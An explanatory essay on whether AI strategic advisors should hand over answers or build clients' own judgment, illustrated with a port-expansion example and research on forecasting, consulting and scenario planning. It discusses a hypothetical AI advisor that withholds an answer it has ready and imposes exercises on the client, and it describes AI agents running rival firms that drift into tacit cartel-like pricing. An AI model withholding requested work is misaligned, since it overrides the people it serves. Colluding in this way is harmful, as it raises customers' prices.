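# Should AI Strategic Advisors Give Answers or Build Their Clients' Own Judgment?

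## What AI strategic advisors do and what the choice is

An AI strategic advisor is an AI system that an organization consults on its long-term, high-stakes choices. It may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a tool a company has built for its board. The client is the person or organization that receives the advice and is responsible for the decision. The advisor can practice answer-giving, which means delivering a finished recommendation or forecast for the client to accept or reject, or judgment-building, which means advising so that the client can handle the next such decision better without help. The distinction is older than AI. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein drew a similar one among human consultants. But a manager who types a question into a chatbot now chooses between the two in seconds, often without noticing.

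### Strategic decisions, and who brings them to AI

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, treats strategy as the choice of actions meant to bring about the future the decision maker wants. Any such choice depends on beliefs, often unspoken, about what causes what. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a consultancy's study of top executives, adds that strategic decisions shape an organization's long-term direction, commit significant resources and carry significant risk. Entering a market or buying a competitor would be such a decision.

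Strategic decisions are also hard to reverse, and feedback on them is slow and noisy. Deloitte's 2026 report on human capital trends borrows Amazon's distinction between two-way doors, which are decisions a manager can undo and so may make quickly, and one-way doors, which call for slow, methodical work. A weather forecaster learns the next morning whether it rained, but a board that approves a factory may wait ten years to see whether it was profitable. By then, luck, competitors and the business cycle have also affected the result. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the decision, or the advice behind it, was good.

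Surveys differ on how much leaders use AI for decisions of this kind. The best-sampled figures suggest light use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical week, 28% used no AI, 41% used it for up to an hour and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours. British executives' use had risen by around half in less than a year, so the average is probably higher now. The researchers did not ask what the executives used AI for.

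Capgemini surveyed 500 executives in August and September 2025. It found that 17% used AI in strategic decisions as a standard practice, 42% used it selectively and 31% were experimenting with it. Most of them relied on it for research, analysis and summaries. Boards seem to be further behind. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) drew on responses from 106 American companies and found mainly administrative and analytical uses, such as condensing reports and preparing questions. Most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI for board work.

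Surveys of attitudes give larger numbers but call for more caution. IBM (2026), which sells AI to large companies, announced that 64% of 2,000 chief executives were comfortable making major strategic decisions "based on AI-generated input". The summary at the top of the same press release describes them as comfortable using AI to "help inform" such decisions, which is a much weaker claim. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported a survey of office workers who use AI, which the research and media company Charter ran in August 2026. Among the 503 executives surveyed, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, twice the share among staff without managerial duties (16.3%). Charter did not observe whether any of these executives followed AI advice on important decisions.

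### One question, two replies

Suppose a port operator's only container terminal is nearly full, and its board must decide whether to build a second one. The new terminal would cost $800 million, take six years to build and stay in use for forty. Whether it pays depends on trade volumes, a rival port up the coast and one shipping line that brings in a third of the containers. The chief executive describes all this to an AI advisor and asks whether to build.

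An advisor that gives answers replies that the operator should build, in two phases. It estimates a 70% chance that traffic will exceed the present terminal's capacity within eight years, names the loss of the big shipping line as the main risk, and offers to draft the board paper.

A judgment-building advisor first asks the planning team to write down its traffic forecast and the evidence that would change it. It then points out that every version of the team's plan assumes the big shipping line will stay, and asks what the port would do if the line left in year four. It also supplies figures on how similar projects elsewhere turned out. It gives its own estimate last, next to the team's, so the team can see where the two differ and work out why.

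Both replies are defensible. The first takes a minute and may well be right. The second takes perhaps several weeks of the managers' time, and they may end up making the same decision the first would have recommended. The two approaches can overlap, since a recommendation can come with its reasons and an advisor who patiently asks questions can still give a number. But an answer-giving advisor succeeds if this decision is good, while a judgment-building advisor also needs the planning team to do better on the next one without the AI. How well people do a task after the AI is gone is called their unaided performance.

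Companies use AI advisors in both ways. According to Capgemini Research Institute, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, consults AI on market trends, technology and customer positioning when planning. Once he and his executives have a draft strategy, he has an AI compare it with competitors' plans, give it a letter grade and recommend improvements. The grade is a ready-made answer, but it judges a plan that the executives worked out together. The chair of a private Finnish company uses ChatGPT during board meetings to test assumptions and generate alternatives to management's proposals, which is closer to building judgment. The investment firm General Atlantic has given an AI named Ada a non-voting place on its investing committee, where it agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. That agreement rate does not show whether working with Ada improves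 or weakens the members' own judgment.

### Two meanings of foresight

People on both sides of this choice appeal to foresight, but they often mean different things by it. Predictive foresight is accuracy in forecasting uncertain outcomes. It is fairly easy to score by recording a probability and later comparing it with what happened. Organizational foresight capacity is an organization's own ability to notice change, imagine different futures, question its assumptions and act on what it learns. Professionals who speak of "strategic foresight" nearly always mean this broader ability, and they do not expect a scenario to come true.

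*Can AI Do Strategy?* offers a useful way to see how far apart the two can lie. The essay sorts strategic reasoning into four levels, adapting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", and each level answers a different question. For the port they might run as follows:

| Level | General question | The port operator's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if present trends continue? | How many containers will arrive in eight years? |
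| 2 | What happens if we take a familiar action? | How much traffic would we lose by raising berth fees? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | What if a shipping line ran the new terminal, as happens in other ports? |
| 4 | What new model would make a desired future possible? | Could the port live from assembling offshore wind turbines and need no second terminal? |

On the lower two levels, the client already has a model of its business, and better prediction within that model helps directly. At the top level, the model itself is in doubt. The board could not learn from even a perfect forecast of container traffic that it should have been forecasting something else. The essay still has AI recombine concepts and stress-test assumptions at this level, but it leaves the framing of the problem and the final commitment to people, at least for now.

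Evidence about one kind of foresight therefore does not settle the other. A tournament in which contestants forecast the success of new ventures can show who predicts best, but not whether a company that buys the winner's forecasts would still notice a change nobody had asked about. Likewise, an organization may run lively scenario workshops and still be very bad at estimating probabilities. A client can buy accurate forecasts from someone else, but its own people must be able to notice changes and question assumptions if that ability is to outlast the contract. The two kinds of foresight surely help each other to some degree, since a team that checks its forecasts against events will find that some of its assumptions were flawed, but progress in one does not prove progress in the other.

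The evidence is also likely to be lopsided. The same essay argues that AI will enter strategy where people can best measure its performance, which need not be where the reasoning is deepest. Forecasts can be scored, but there is no obvious way to score an organization's readiness to question itself, so a gain in forecasting is much easier to demonstrate than a loss of that readiness.

### How AI enters scanning and scenario work

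*AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, covers the broader kind of foresight. It reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries, who explore possible futures for governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. Two-thirds already used AI in this work. Of those users, 69% used it for trend analysis, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning, the search for early and often faint signs of change. The respondents were engaged members of professional foresight networks, so the percentages may not hold for planning departments in general.

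Most users had AI gather and condense research material, which sped up their work by about 10–15%. A more advanced group also had it propose scenarios and stress-test ideas that people had come up with. Very few had built it into the whole process, with custom tools or agents that collect signals continuously. Asked for the main benefit, 39% of users named saved time, the most common answer, and 12% named idea generation and creativity.

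Their leading complaint, at 30%, was shallow, unoriginal or unreliable output. This is probably the most outdated finding, because the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those of mid-2025. The white paper also warns of "deskilling". Better models, if anything, increase that worry, since they give staff less reason to do the work themselves. At the port, an analyst who reads the shipping press every week may learn to sense when a line is about to change its routes. An AI digest can report the same news in a sentence, but it is uncertain whether an analyst who reads only the digest would ever develop that sense, and whether the port still needs someone who has it.

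### Four ways of leaning on a machine

Four terms recur in the research on this worry, and they are easy to run together.

Cognitive offloading is handing part of one's thinking to an outside aid. People do this harmlessly with calendars and spreadsheets. The port's chief executive does it by asking the advisor for a list of risks before trying to write one.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because a tool or another person does the work. It has happened at the port if, after five years of AI forecasts, nobody in planning can build a traffic forecast, including the recruits who never had to learn. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* found that 35% of about 600 directors of American public companies put a similar problem, overreliance on AI and the weakening of human judgment, among their three main AI concerns. More directors chose cybersecurity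 and data risks (69%) and investment without clear returns (44%).

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. Yves Caseau, chief data and information officer of the tyre maker Michelin, told Capgemini that someone who trusts such a system blindly "may not notice when it makes a mistake". The port's planners become complacent when they stop comparing the advisor's forecasts with the quarterly figures because the last eight forecasts were fine.

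Automation bias is following a system's advice over other available evidence, even when the advice is wrong. Suppose the finance director has a letter in which the big shipping line hints that it may leave, but trusts the advisor's forecast that it will stay and approves a plan based on that forecast. Unlike the complacent planners, who never looked for contrary evidence, the finance director already had it.

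Offloading need not lead to any of the other three. A client can hand over a task, keep the skill and go on checking.

### Where the positions part

Some people think advisors should give the best answer available, some think they should build the client's judgment, and others think it depends on the task and on what the client wants. Much of their disagreement is about four questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

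The choice depends partly on whether the client's judgment still improves decisions. If the port's board tends to make good AI recommendations worse when it reviews them, weeks spent training its judgment achieve little, and the case for plain answers is strong. If the board knows things the advisor does not about the harbour, the unions or the shipping line's owners, its judgment is worth maintaining.

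People can still learn when they receive finished answers. Students learn from worked solutions, and a manager who reads fifty well-argued recommendations might pick up a good deal from them. How the advisor presents an answer, and whether the client tries the problem first, may affect the client's skill more than whether the advisor gives one.

How often an AI advisor gives bad advice is a separate question from whether clients catch it. When the advisor gives answers, the usual safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. This safeguard works only as well as that person can spot a wrong answer among many right ones, and errors in strategic decisions will not show up in the results for years.

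The last question is whether organizations become dependent on their advisors, which can happen even if individual managers keep their skills. The planners at the port might all stay capable while the company, seeing how well the AI performs, stops replacing those who retire. When the board has to decide on a third terminal, it may have no one left who can tell it whether the advisor is any good, or what to do if the vendor doubles its price.

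## The case for delivering answers

Organizations buy many skills that they never try to learn. The port operator hires lawyers to draft its contracts and engineers to design its quay walls, and nobody expects its board to be able to do either job. People who want AI advisors to give plain answers think the operator can often buy strategic analysis the same way. They also point out that formal methods of prediction have a long record of matching or beating experts, and that a client who asks for a recommendation has a right to expect one.

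### Buying a skill instead of learning it

Executives have little time. If the port's managers spend weeks learning to forecast better, they have less time to negotiate with the big shipping line. Even if the chief executive could become a better forecaster than anyone for hire, the training might be a poor use of time, because the port can buy a forecast but cannot easily hire a negotiator whose word carries as much weight as the chief executive's. Economists call this comparative advantage.

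Practice is also useful only if people use the skill again. A port may build one terminal in twenty years, and by the time it builds another, most of the people who learned from the first will have left. On this view, deciding on a terminal is less like keeping the accounts than like fighting a lawsuit, which companies do not train their managers to do.

In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Anderson and McKenzie (2022) compared teaching small businesses a skill with supplying it to them. They ran the experiment with a government support scheme in Lagos and Abuja, Nigeria. The 753 firms had 2 to 15 workers and average profits of around $1,000 a month. Almost all the owners had some higher education, and none had already handed both accounting and marketing to someone else. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to one of four kinds of help or to a control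 group that got none, with about 150 firms in each group.

| Group | What the firm received | Cost per firm | Business practices after two years | Sales, profits and jobs after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours of online lessons and 12 days of classes for the owner | About $2,000 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Consulting | 88 hours of one-to-one advice for the owner over six to nine months | About $4,000 | Better, especially in finance | Higher |
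| Insourcing | Help in hiring a full-time marketing or accounting worker, with a wage subsidy that shrank over eight months | About $2,000 | Better, especially in marketing | Unclear |
| Outsourcing | A subsidy, shrinking over nine months, for an outside specialist who worked about one day a week | About $2,000 | Better, especially in marketing | Higher |

Owners who have just taken a course know what they ought to say in a survey, so the researchers did not rely on their word alone. They tracked 41 business practices and verified 21 of them, for instance by looking at a firm's balance sheet or web page, according to *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something*, McKenzie's World Bank account of the project. Independent scorers rated the quality of each firm's online marketing without knowing what help the firm had received.

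*Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (VoxDev, 2021), a summary by the same two researchers, reports that insourcing and outsourcing added 8 to 10 percentage points to the share of marketing and digital marketing practices that firms used. Training courses elsewhere typically add about five points, or one new practice for every twenty an owner hears about. The Nigerian course may have had an effect that large too, since the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

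Outsourcing raised profits by about $98 a month. At that rate, the extra profit would cover the subsidies ($1,315) in just over a year and the full cost of the scheme in under two. The data on insourcing are consistent with anything from no effect on growth to an effect as large as that of outsourcing. The researchers had planned for 2,000 firms, and the smaller sample made all the growth estimates imprecise. Still, at least a third of the firms kept their specialists once the subsidies ended, which suggests those owners thought the specialists were worth the money.

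Anderson and McKenzie conclude that both ways of hiring specialists worked better than training and at least as well as consulting, at half the cost of consulting. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes policy experiments, reports that the trainers had over 15 years of work experience on average, while the insourced workers were about 29 years old and had 3.5 years. Firms did better when a fairly junior person did their marketing than when a much more experienced trainer taught the owner how to do it.

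However, the consultants also mostly told owners how to do things, and their clients grew, so the experiment is stronger evidence against short general courses than against teaching itself. Months of teaching tailored to one firm worked, but cost twice as much. An AI advisor might offer that kind of coaching for far less than $4,000, which would remove much of the specialists' advantage. The researchers also measured what the firms did rather than what the owners could have done alone. A firm could keep using a website that a specialist built without its owner learning how to build one.

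### Rules, experts and noise

The argument from consistency goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and reaches a conclusion in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in these the formula did at least as well as the experts.

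The earliest study concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and past employment, and counted how many were favorable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had judged the same kind of cases. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They had also left many cases undecided.

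Experts usually predicted no better than formulas, even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted students' grades after reading their files and test results and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high school grades did about as well as the counselors for women and better for men. Grove later gathered 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and human behavior. The formula clearly won in 64 of them, the two roughly tied in 64, and the experts won in 8, although the experts had more information in most of the studies. The experts' years of experience made little or no difference.

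Part of the explanation is noise, meaning that a person who sees the same facts on two occasions often reaches different conclusions. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that this inconsistency makes judgments less accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians, because each one applied the clinician's own way of weighing the evidence consistently.

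Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the formula wins almost by definition once people agree to judge forecasts by their average score. Take a group of cases that look identical in the data, and let *q* be the fraction in which the event happens. A forecaster gives each case a probability *p*. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty for the group is

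*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best forecast is *p* = *q*, the group's own rate. Suppose that 60% of port expansions of a certain type pay off. Someone who always says 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. An expert who says 40% on some days and 80% on others, equally often and for no good reason, also averages 60%, but this noise adds 0.04 to the average penalty, raising it to 0.28.

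Defenders of experts can object that cases are never quite identical, and Meehl agreed that an expert may know something the table leaves out. His example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the table that week. But Meehl argued that we should count how often experts are right when they announce an exception. If they see exceptions too often, the table is still more accurate.

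The harder problem for strategy is that the result holds only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. Recht notes that Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. "Will traffic exceed our capacity within eight years?" fits the conditions reasonably well if enough similar ports have kept records, but "What should this port live from?" does not fit them at all. A general chatbot also differs from Meehl's formulas because it can give a different recommendation when the client rewords the question. The parole and college studies therefore make it plausible that an AI could forecast better than a board, but they do not establish it. A forecasting tournament on new ventures is closer to the decisions at issue.

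Executives may not, however, have a finely trained intuition that the machine lacks. McKinsey's *Strategic decisions when can you trust your gut* is an interview with two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman, a skeptic about expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how skilled firefighters use it. They agree that intuition can be trusted where situations are regular enough to learn from and people get feedback on their judgments. Klein said that entering markets, buying companies and investing in research don't really meet that standard, though all have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence. This helps the case for answers, because executives may have less good judgment to protect than they believe. But the same irregularity leaves a statistical method with few comparable cases to draw on, so a confident number from an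 AI deserves some of the same suspicion.

### When advice works without authority

The economist Joshua Gans argues that AI strategists may have the least need for the power to give orders where their analysis is best. That power might seem necessary because an accurate answer doesn't help a company whose managers ignore it.

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) adapts a theory by Eric Van den Steen, who defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, a company faces several connected decisions, each with its own manager. The company earns more when each decision is right in itself and when the decisions fit together. A strategist, human or AI, can control a decision by making it outright, or influence it by announcing a recommendation that the manager may ignore.

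Let *s* be the chance that the strategist's view of a decision is right, *m* the chance that the manager's view is right, and *a* the chance that the manager follows the recommendation. Under control, the decision is right with probability *s*. Under influence, the probability is *as* + (1 − *a*)*m*. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain in accuracy from control:

(1 − *a*)(*s* − *m*).

The benefit of control is small if managers would follow the advice anyway, or if the strategist knows little more than they do. Gans's full model adds the value of making decisions fit together, and the benefit of control also shrinks there as agreement grows.

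Gans illustrates the idea with two decisions at a manufacturer. For organizing the supply chain, where data are plentiful, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. If the AI has only influence, the decision is right 88.5% of the time, so giving it control would add only 1.5 percentage points. For entering a new market, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but the manager follows the advice only 40% of the time. Giving the AI control would raise the success rate from 64% to 70%.

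Control matters most when the AI has enough data to find something useful but not enough to convince people. With almost no data, it has little to offer, and with abundant data, managers can see why it is right and go along with it. Gans suggests giving the AI formal control under human oversight in the middle range, and leaving decisions that depend heavily on judgment to people, with the AI as advisor. Where data are rich, the AI would influence decisions while people kept formal control, so that someone remained accountable.

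This picture appeals to supporters of answer-giving because a client could get most of the benefit of a good answer without giving up any power. But Gans presents the paper as a thought experiment, and the percentages are invented. The paper also assumes that AI is strong with data and weak in judgment, a division that Gans admits is partly based on stereotypes about machines and people. AI has improved a lot since the paper appeared in April 2025, and the boundary between the two kinds of decision may have moved.

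The formula also implies that if the AI is right less often than the manager, every increase in agreement makes the decision worse. Gans expects agreement to rise because managers can check the evidence. If they instead agree out of habit, or because the advice is well written, they will cooperate just as smoothly, but the company will lose the protection against bad advice that checking provides.

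### Asking for advice and getting questions

Suppose the port's chief executive asks the advisor directly whether to build. The advisor has an estimate ready but replies with exercises for the planning team, only because the client would benefit from the effort. The chief executive has already decided how to use the advisor, and the advisor has overruled that decision. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means overriding a competent adult's choice for that person's own good.

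The complaint is only about making clients earn the answer, which they can fairly resent. It doesn't apply to an advisor that asks how long the port's lease runs because it needs to know that to give a good answer, or to one that says honestly that the evidence is too thin for a recommendation. An advisor can also give the answer and offer the exercises as well without being disrespectful. But if a company that sells a chatbot decides that its users should think harder, it makes that choice for a great many people who never asked it to.

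The charge that withholding answers is paternalistic is weaker for organizations than for individuals. If relying on the AI leaves the planning team unable to do its job, the chief executive who wanted a quick recommendation may already have left, and the harm will fall on shareholders and the next chief executive. Withholding the answer might then protect people other than the one asking, which is not paternalism. But the board already has the authority to address this by requiring the team to record its own forecast before anyone consults the AI. An advisor can enforce that rule on the client's behalf, but it has no authority to impose one itself.

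### The judgment that directs the firm

Of the Nigerian owners who hired a specialist, 80% chose help with marketing and selling over accounting, according to UT Austin News' *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit*. They judged for themselves what their businesses lacked. This points to the main objection to the argument from specialization, which is that buying a function is different from buying judgment about which functions a firm needs and what it is trying to become. If a board buys that judgment too, it is hard to see who in the company could tell good advice from bad.

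Slow feedback makes the difference larger. An owner can see within months whether a new website brings in customers, and can replace a marketer who fails. The port's board can't judge a terminal that quickly, and a poor advisor could sell it a lot of advice in the meantime. Buyers need help choosing providers even for ordinary services. The Nigerian project screened its specialists for quality, and in a follow-up experiment Anderson and McKenzie found that firms lacked information about providers. A board comparing strategic advisors has much less information.

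A strategy from an outsider may also be harder to carry out. Gans cites Van den Steen's theoretical result that companies get better strategies, and execute them better, when the chief executive or another key decision maker formulates them. Managers adapt their plans to a strategy only if they believe the company will stick to it, and an outsider who controls none of the important decisions cannot promise that.

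Defenders of giving answers can reply that the client may still frame the question and commit to the plan. The port's board would decide what question to ask, how much risk it can bear and what it owes the town. The AI would forecast and recommend. The board would then accept or reject the recommendation and announce the plan on its own authority. This largely answers Van den Steen's point about credibility, and it resembles what happened in Nigeria, where owners chose the function and specialists did the work. A good answer can also question the client's framing. An advisor asked whether to build a terminal can reply that the port should first find out whether its biggest customer is leaving.

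This reply is convincing for a single decision but less so for a long series of them, because it assumes that a board can stay good at framing questions while someone else does all the analysis. People often discover the right question by doing the work. For example, a planner who builds the traffic forecast by hand soon notices how much of it depends on one shipping line. Research on companies that hire consultants, including a study of Belgian firms, offers some evidence on how years of buying advice affect the buyer. If people learn to frame questions by doing analysis, the port cannot buy all of its analysis and expect to keep that skill for long.

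## The case for building the client's judgment

A central argument for building the client's judgment is that people find the right question by doing the analysis themselves. Consultants and corporate planners came to this idea decades before chatbots, after watching good advice go unused.

### Three kinds of help

In 1965 Edgar Schein of MIT began sitting in on the weekly meetings of a young technology company whose executives wanted to work better as a group. They shouted and interrupted each other, and he told them so. They thanked him, agreed that it was bad, and kept doing it for months. Schein recalls in *A General Philosophy of Helping*, a 1990 essay for MIT Sloan Management Review, that he had misunderstood their behavior. Nobody in the industry knew which products would work, and the executives were arguing to test their ideas. He became useful once he stopped correcting their behavior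 and began writing down the ideas that were getting lost in the arguments.

Schein came to distinguish three models of helping, each of which works only under certain conditions.

| Model | What the helper does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Buying expertise | Supplies the information the client asks for | The client knows the real problem and has described it, the helper has the information, and the client has thought about what will follow from getting it |
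| Doctor and patient | Finds out what is wrong and prescribes a cure | The client points to the right trouble spot, tells the truth about it, accepts the diagnosis, follows the prescription and stays well after the helper leaves |
| Process consultation | Works through the problem with the client, mostly by asking questions | The client senses that something is wrong but not what, knows best which remedy will fit the organization, and will gain from learning to solve such problems |

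The port's chief executive is trying to buy expertise by asking whether to build a second terminal. That works if the port's real problem is a shortage of capacity. If it is dependence on one shipping line, a correct answer about capacity could do harm. Schein thought clients often asked about the wrong problem. He also thought that clients who hand a problem over can relax, wait for the recommendation and then distance themselves from it.

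He advised helpers to start with questions, because they do not yet know what kind of help the client needs, and to offer expertise when the client needs it, for instance to prevent a mistake. Even then, he preferred to present his ideas as options ("Have you thought about options A or B?") so that the client still had to choose. He also thought a consultant may refuse a request that would harm people outside the conversation, such as a manager's subordinates.

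The evidence for all this is Schein's own practice over thirty years, and one of his reasons is weaker now. He argued that an outsider can't learn enough about a company to recommend a single course of action, but an AI that has read the port's contracts, emails and board minutes may know more about the company than any one of its directors. His point that clients hold back from someone else's answer doesn't depend on how much the advisor knows.

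### What Shell's planners tried to change

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made the best-known attempt to change how managers think. Pierre Wack, an economist who led the work there from 1971 to 1981, described it in *Scenarios* (1985). He argued that forecasts are usually right because they assume tomorrow will resemble today, so people come to trust them, but that they fail when the world shifts and the company most needs them.

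By 1972 Wack's team expected an oil shock. They had compared each producing country's reserves with its ability to spend more oil money, and found no country with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil would therefore have little reason to pump it as fast as the rest of the world wanted. Shell's managers, who had spent their careers expanding, found this hard to believe. So the planners also wrote up the comfortable future and listed what it would require, which they called three miracles:

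- Explorers would have to find enough new oil in every region at once. Shell's own staff gave each region about a 30% chance. With five independent regions, that would make the chance of finding it in all five about 1 in 400.
- Producing countries would have to sell their oil as fast as consumers wanted it and leave the money in banks to lose value through inflation.
- There could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because nobody would have any spare capacity.

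Managers liked the presentations, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on them. Wack concluded that managers decide according to a mental model of their business, and that unless the planners changed that model, their scenarios would be "like water on a stone". In 1973 the planners addressed each group's own worries, telling exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and refiners that refining would become a low-growth industry.

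The planners had a forecast that turned out to be right, which is what an answer-giving advisor would supply, but most of the company did not use it. This is good evidence that a correct answer may not be enough. It is weaker evidence that the new approach worked, because Wack admits that the oil embargo of October 1973 persuaded any managers who still doubted. The planners also had something to teach only because they had forecast well.

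Arie de Geus, who later ran planning at Shell, argued in *Planning as Learning* (1988) that the whole purpose of planning is learning. In the magazine strategy+business's summary of his argument, a company will stay ahead of rivals who steal its ideas if it can keep innovating and developing its people. His *Stockton Lecture* (1990) added that everyone who must carry out a decision has to work through to the conclusion themselves, and that companies that save time by leaving people out usually lose it again in implementation.

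De Geus's favorite example dates from 1985, when oil cost $28 a barrel and was rising. According to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, the planners asked Shell's top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16. The managers had to say what governments, competitors and Shell would do, without arguing about whether the fall would happen. Shell then put 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price was $10, and Shell announced two new North Sea fields while other companies were laying people off. The planners had the number wrong and had given no probability, so the exercise was unremarkable as a forecast, but it left the managers with a plan. However, this is de Geus's own account, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without the meeting.

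De Geus's website also contains the evidence most awkward for his side. *Strategy Reviews as Learning* describes a team of internal consultants who interviewed a unit's managers, showed them their own unspoken assumptions and helped them build a shared picture of their business. In four years the team worked with about 40 Shell companies and units. These clients were delighted, and many made hard decisions they had been putting off. Yet when Shell checked two to three years later, it found no trace of the more disciplined methods the consultants had introduced. Top management also worried that managers were calling in the consultants whenever they met a real difficulty. Clients can evidently come to depend on an advisor who asks good questions, and an AI that asks them at any hour could strengthen the habit.

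### Practical wisdom and the lack of time

Shell's consultants had weeks to work with a team, but a manager with a chatbot may have ten minutes. University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) presents a theory of how using AI could affect managers' judgement, published by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues in the *Academy of Management Review*. The theory concerns what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right and workable in a particular situation. Managers develop it through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with other people.

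On this theory, managers under time pressure ask the AI for an answer instead of questioning colleagues, looking for a different view or having an awkward conversation with a customer. Managers also learn from those steps, so after enough shortcuts they understand the organization less well and have more reason to ask the AI next time. Lindebaum and his colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling".

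Having to defend a decision may reverse the effect. Suppose the port's head of planning must justify a traffic forecast to a skeptical board. The board will not accept "the AI said so", and AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so the planner has to test assumptions and try alternatives to fill the gaps. Doing this work strengthens the planner's judgment, an effect the researchers call "epistemic up-skilling".

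This is a conceptual model, with no data to show that managers behave this way. Experiments on skill loss test parts of the first half. The second half seems weaker, because it relies on the AI's explanations having gaps that a manager can see. Current models can produce a fluent defense of almost any plan, and the head of planning could read one out. Accountability would then improve the presentation but not anyone's understanding, unless a director asked a question the defense didn't cover.

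### Lock-in during good times

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), a mathematical paper from the same special issue as *Can AI Do Strategy?*, raises a similar concern, but it assumes that AI does strategy extremely well. In the paper, every firm in a market lets its own AI agent choose its business model. The agent has a catalog of possible models, perhaps trillions, and a set of theories, one of them correct, about what each model would lead to. In each period, it picks the model with the highest forecast profit over a fixed horizon. The firm adopts that model, and the agent updates its beliefs based on the result. The agent never observes what would have happened under a model it did not pick.

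The paper proves that such a market eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent forecasts the results of its firm's actions almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its forecasts. But its beliefs about untried business models can stay wrong forever, because no result corrects them. The firms may keep launching products, but they stop trying new business models long before they have tried every one in the catalog.

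An example with two firms shows how this happens. Each can make 22.5, 30 or 45 units at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. At the start, each AI estimates profits of 837, 778 and 534 from the three options, so both choose 22.5. The price is then 55 and each firm earns about 1,013, which is more than either AI estimated, so both keep choosing 22.5. Neither discovers that it could earn 1,125 by making 30 units while its rival stayed at 22.5. If both made 30, each would earn only 900, so both firms profit from not discovering this. They behave like a cartel without having agreed to, and their customers pay 55 per unit instead of the 40 they would pay if both firms made 30.

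A human manager can restart the learning by adding a business model that the catalog lacks, such as assembling wind turbines at the port. The manager may not want to. In the paper's model, a search for a cheaper way to run the business pays only if

*ηδ*ᵈ(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*ᵈ)*V*.

On the left, *η* is the chance that the search succeeds, *s* is the yearly saving if it does, and *δ* is what a dollar next year is worth today. The market takes *d* years to settle again, and *ω* is the chance that it returns to comfortable profits instead of fierce competition. On the right, *K* is the cost of the search, *φ* is the loss from disruption and retaliation, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before.

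The important term is *V*, the value of the present business, because the more successful the firm is, the larger the expected gain needed to justify a search. Suppose, with invented figures, that the port has a 50% chance of finding a way to save $10 million a year. The search costs $5 million and disruption another $5 million. The port values next year's dollar at 95 cents, expects three unsettled years and puts the chance of a comfortable outcome at 80%. The left side comes to about $51 million. If the present business is worth $400 million, the right side is about $39 million and the port should search. If the business is worth $800 million, the right side is about $67 million and the managers would rationally leave things alone. The formula exaggerates the effect by assuming that the firm earns nothing while the market resettles, but a firm that is doing well does have more to lose from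 disruption.

It is less clear how much of this counts against AI, because firms run entirely by people also learn only from what they try and, as the paper acknowledges, get stuck in the same way. The paper gives people a special role because they can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete and look for what is missing. It argues that present AI cannot do this, citing among other evidence low scores on abstract puzzles that the best models now solve. It leaves open whether the human advantage will last. In a footnote, the paper points out that a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that the manager is aware of something the AI's catalog omits. Even then, the company would still need someone who looks for what is missing and is willing to disrupt a year that is going well.

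### Who answers for the decision

A board that follows an AI's recommendation is still responsible for the result. Supporters of building the client's judgment argue that directors can't properly answer for a plan if they don't understand why it is supposed to work.

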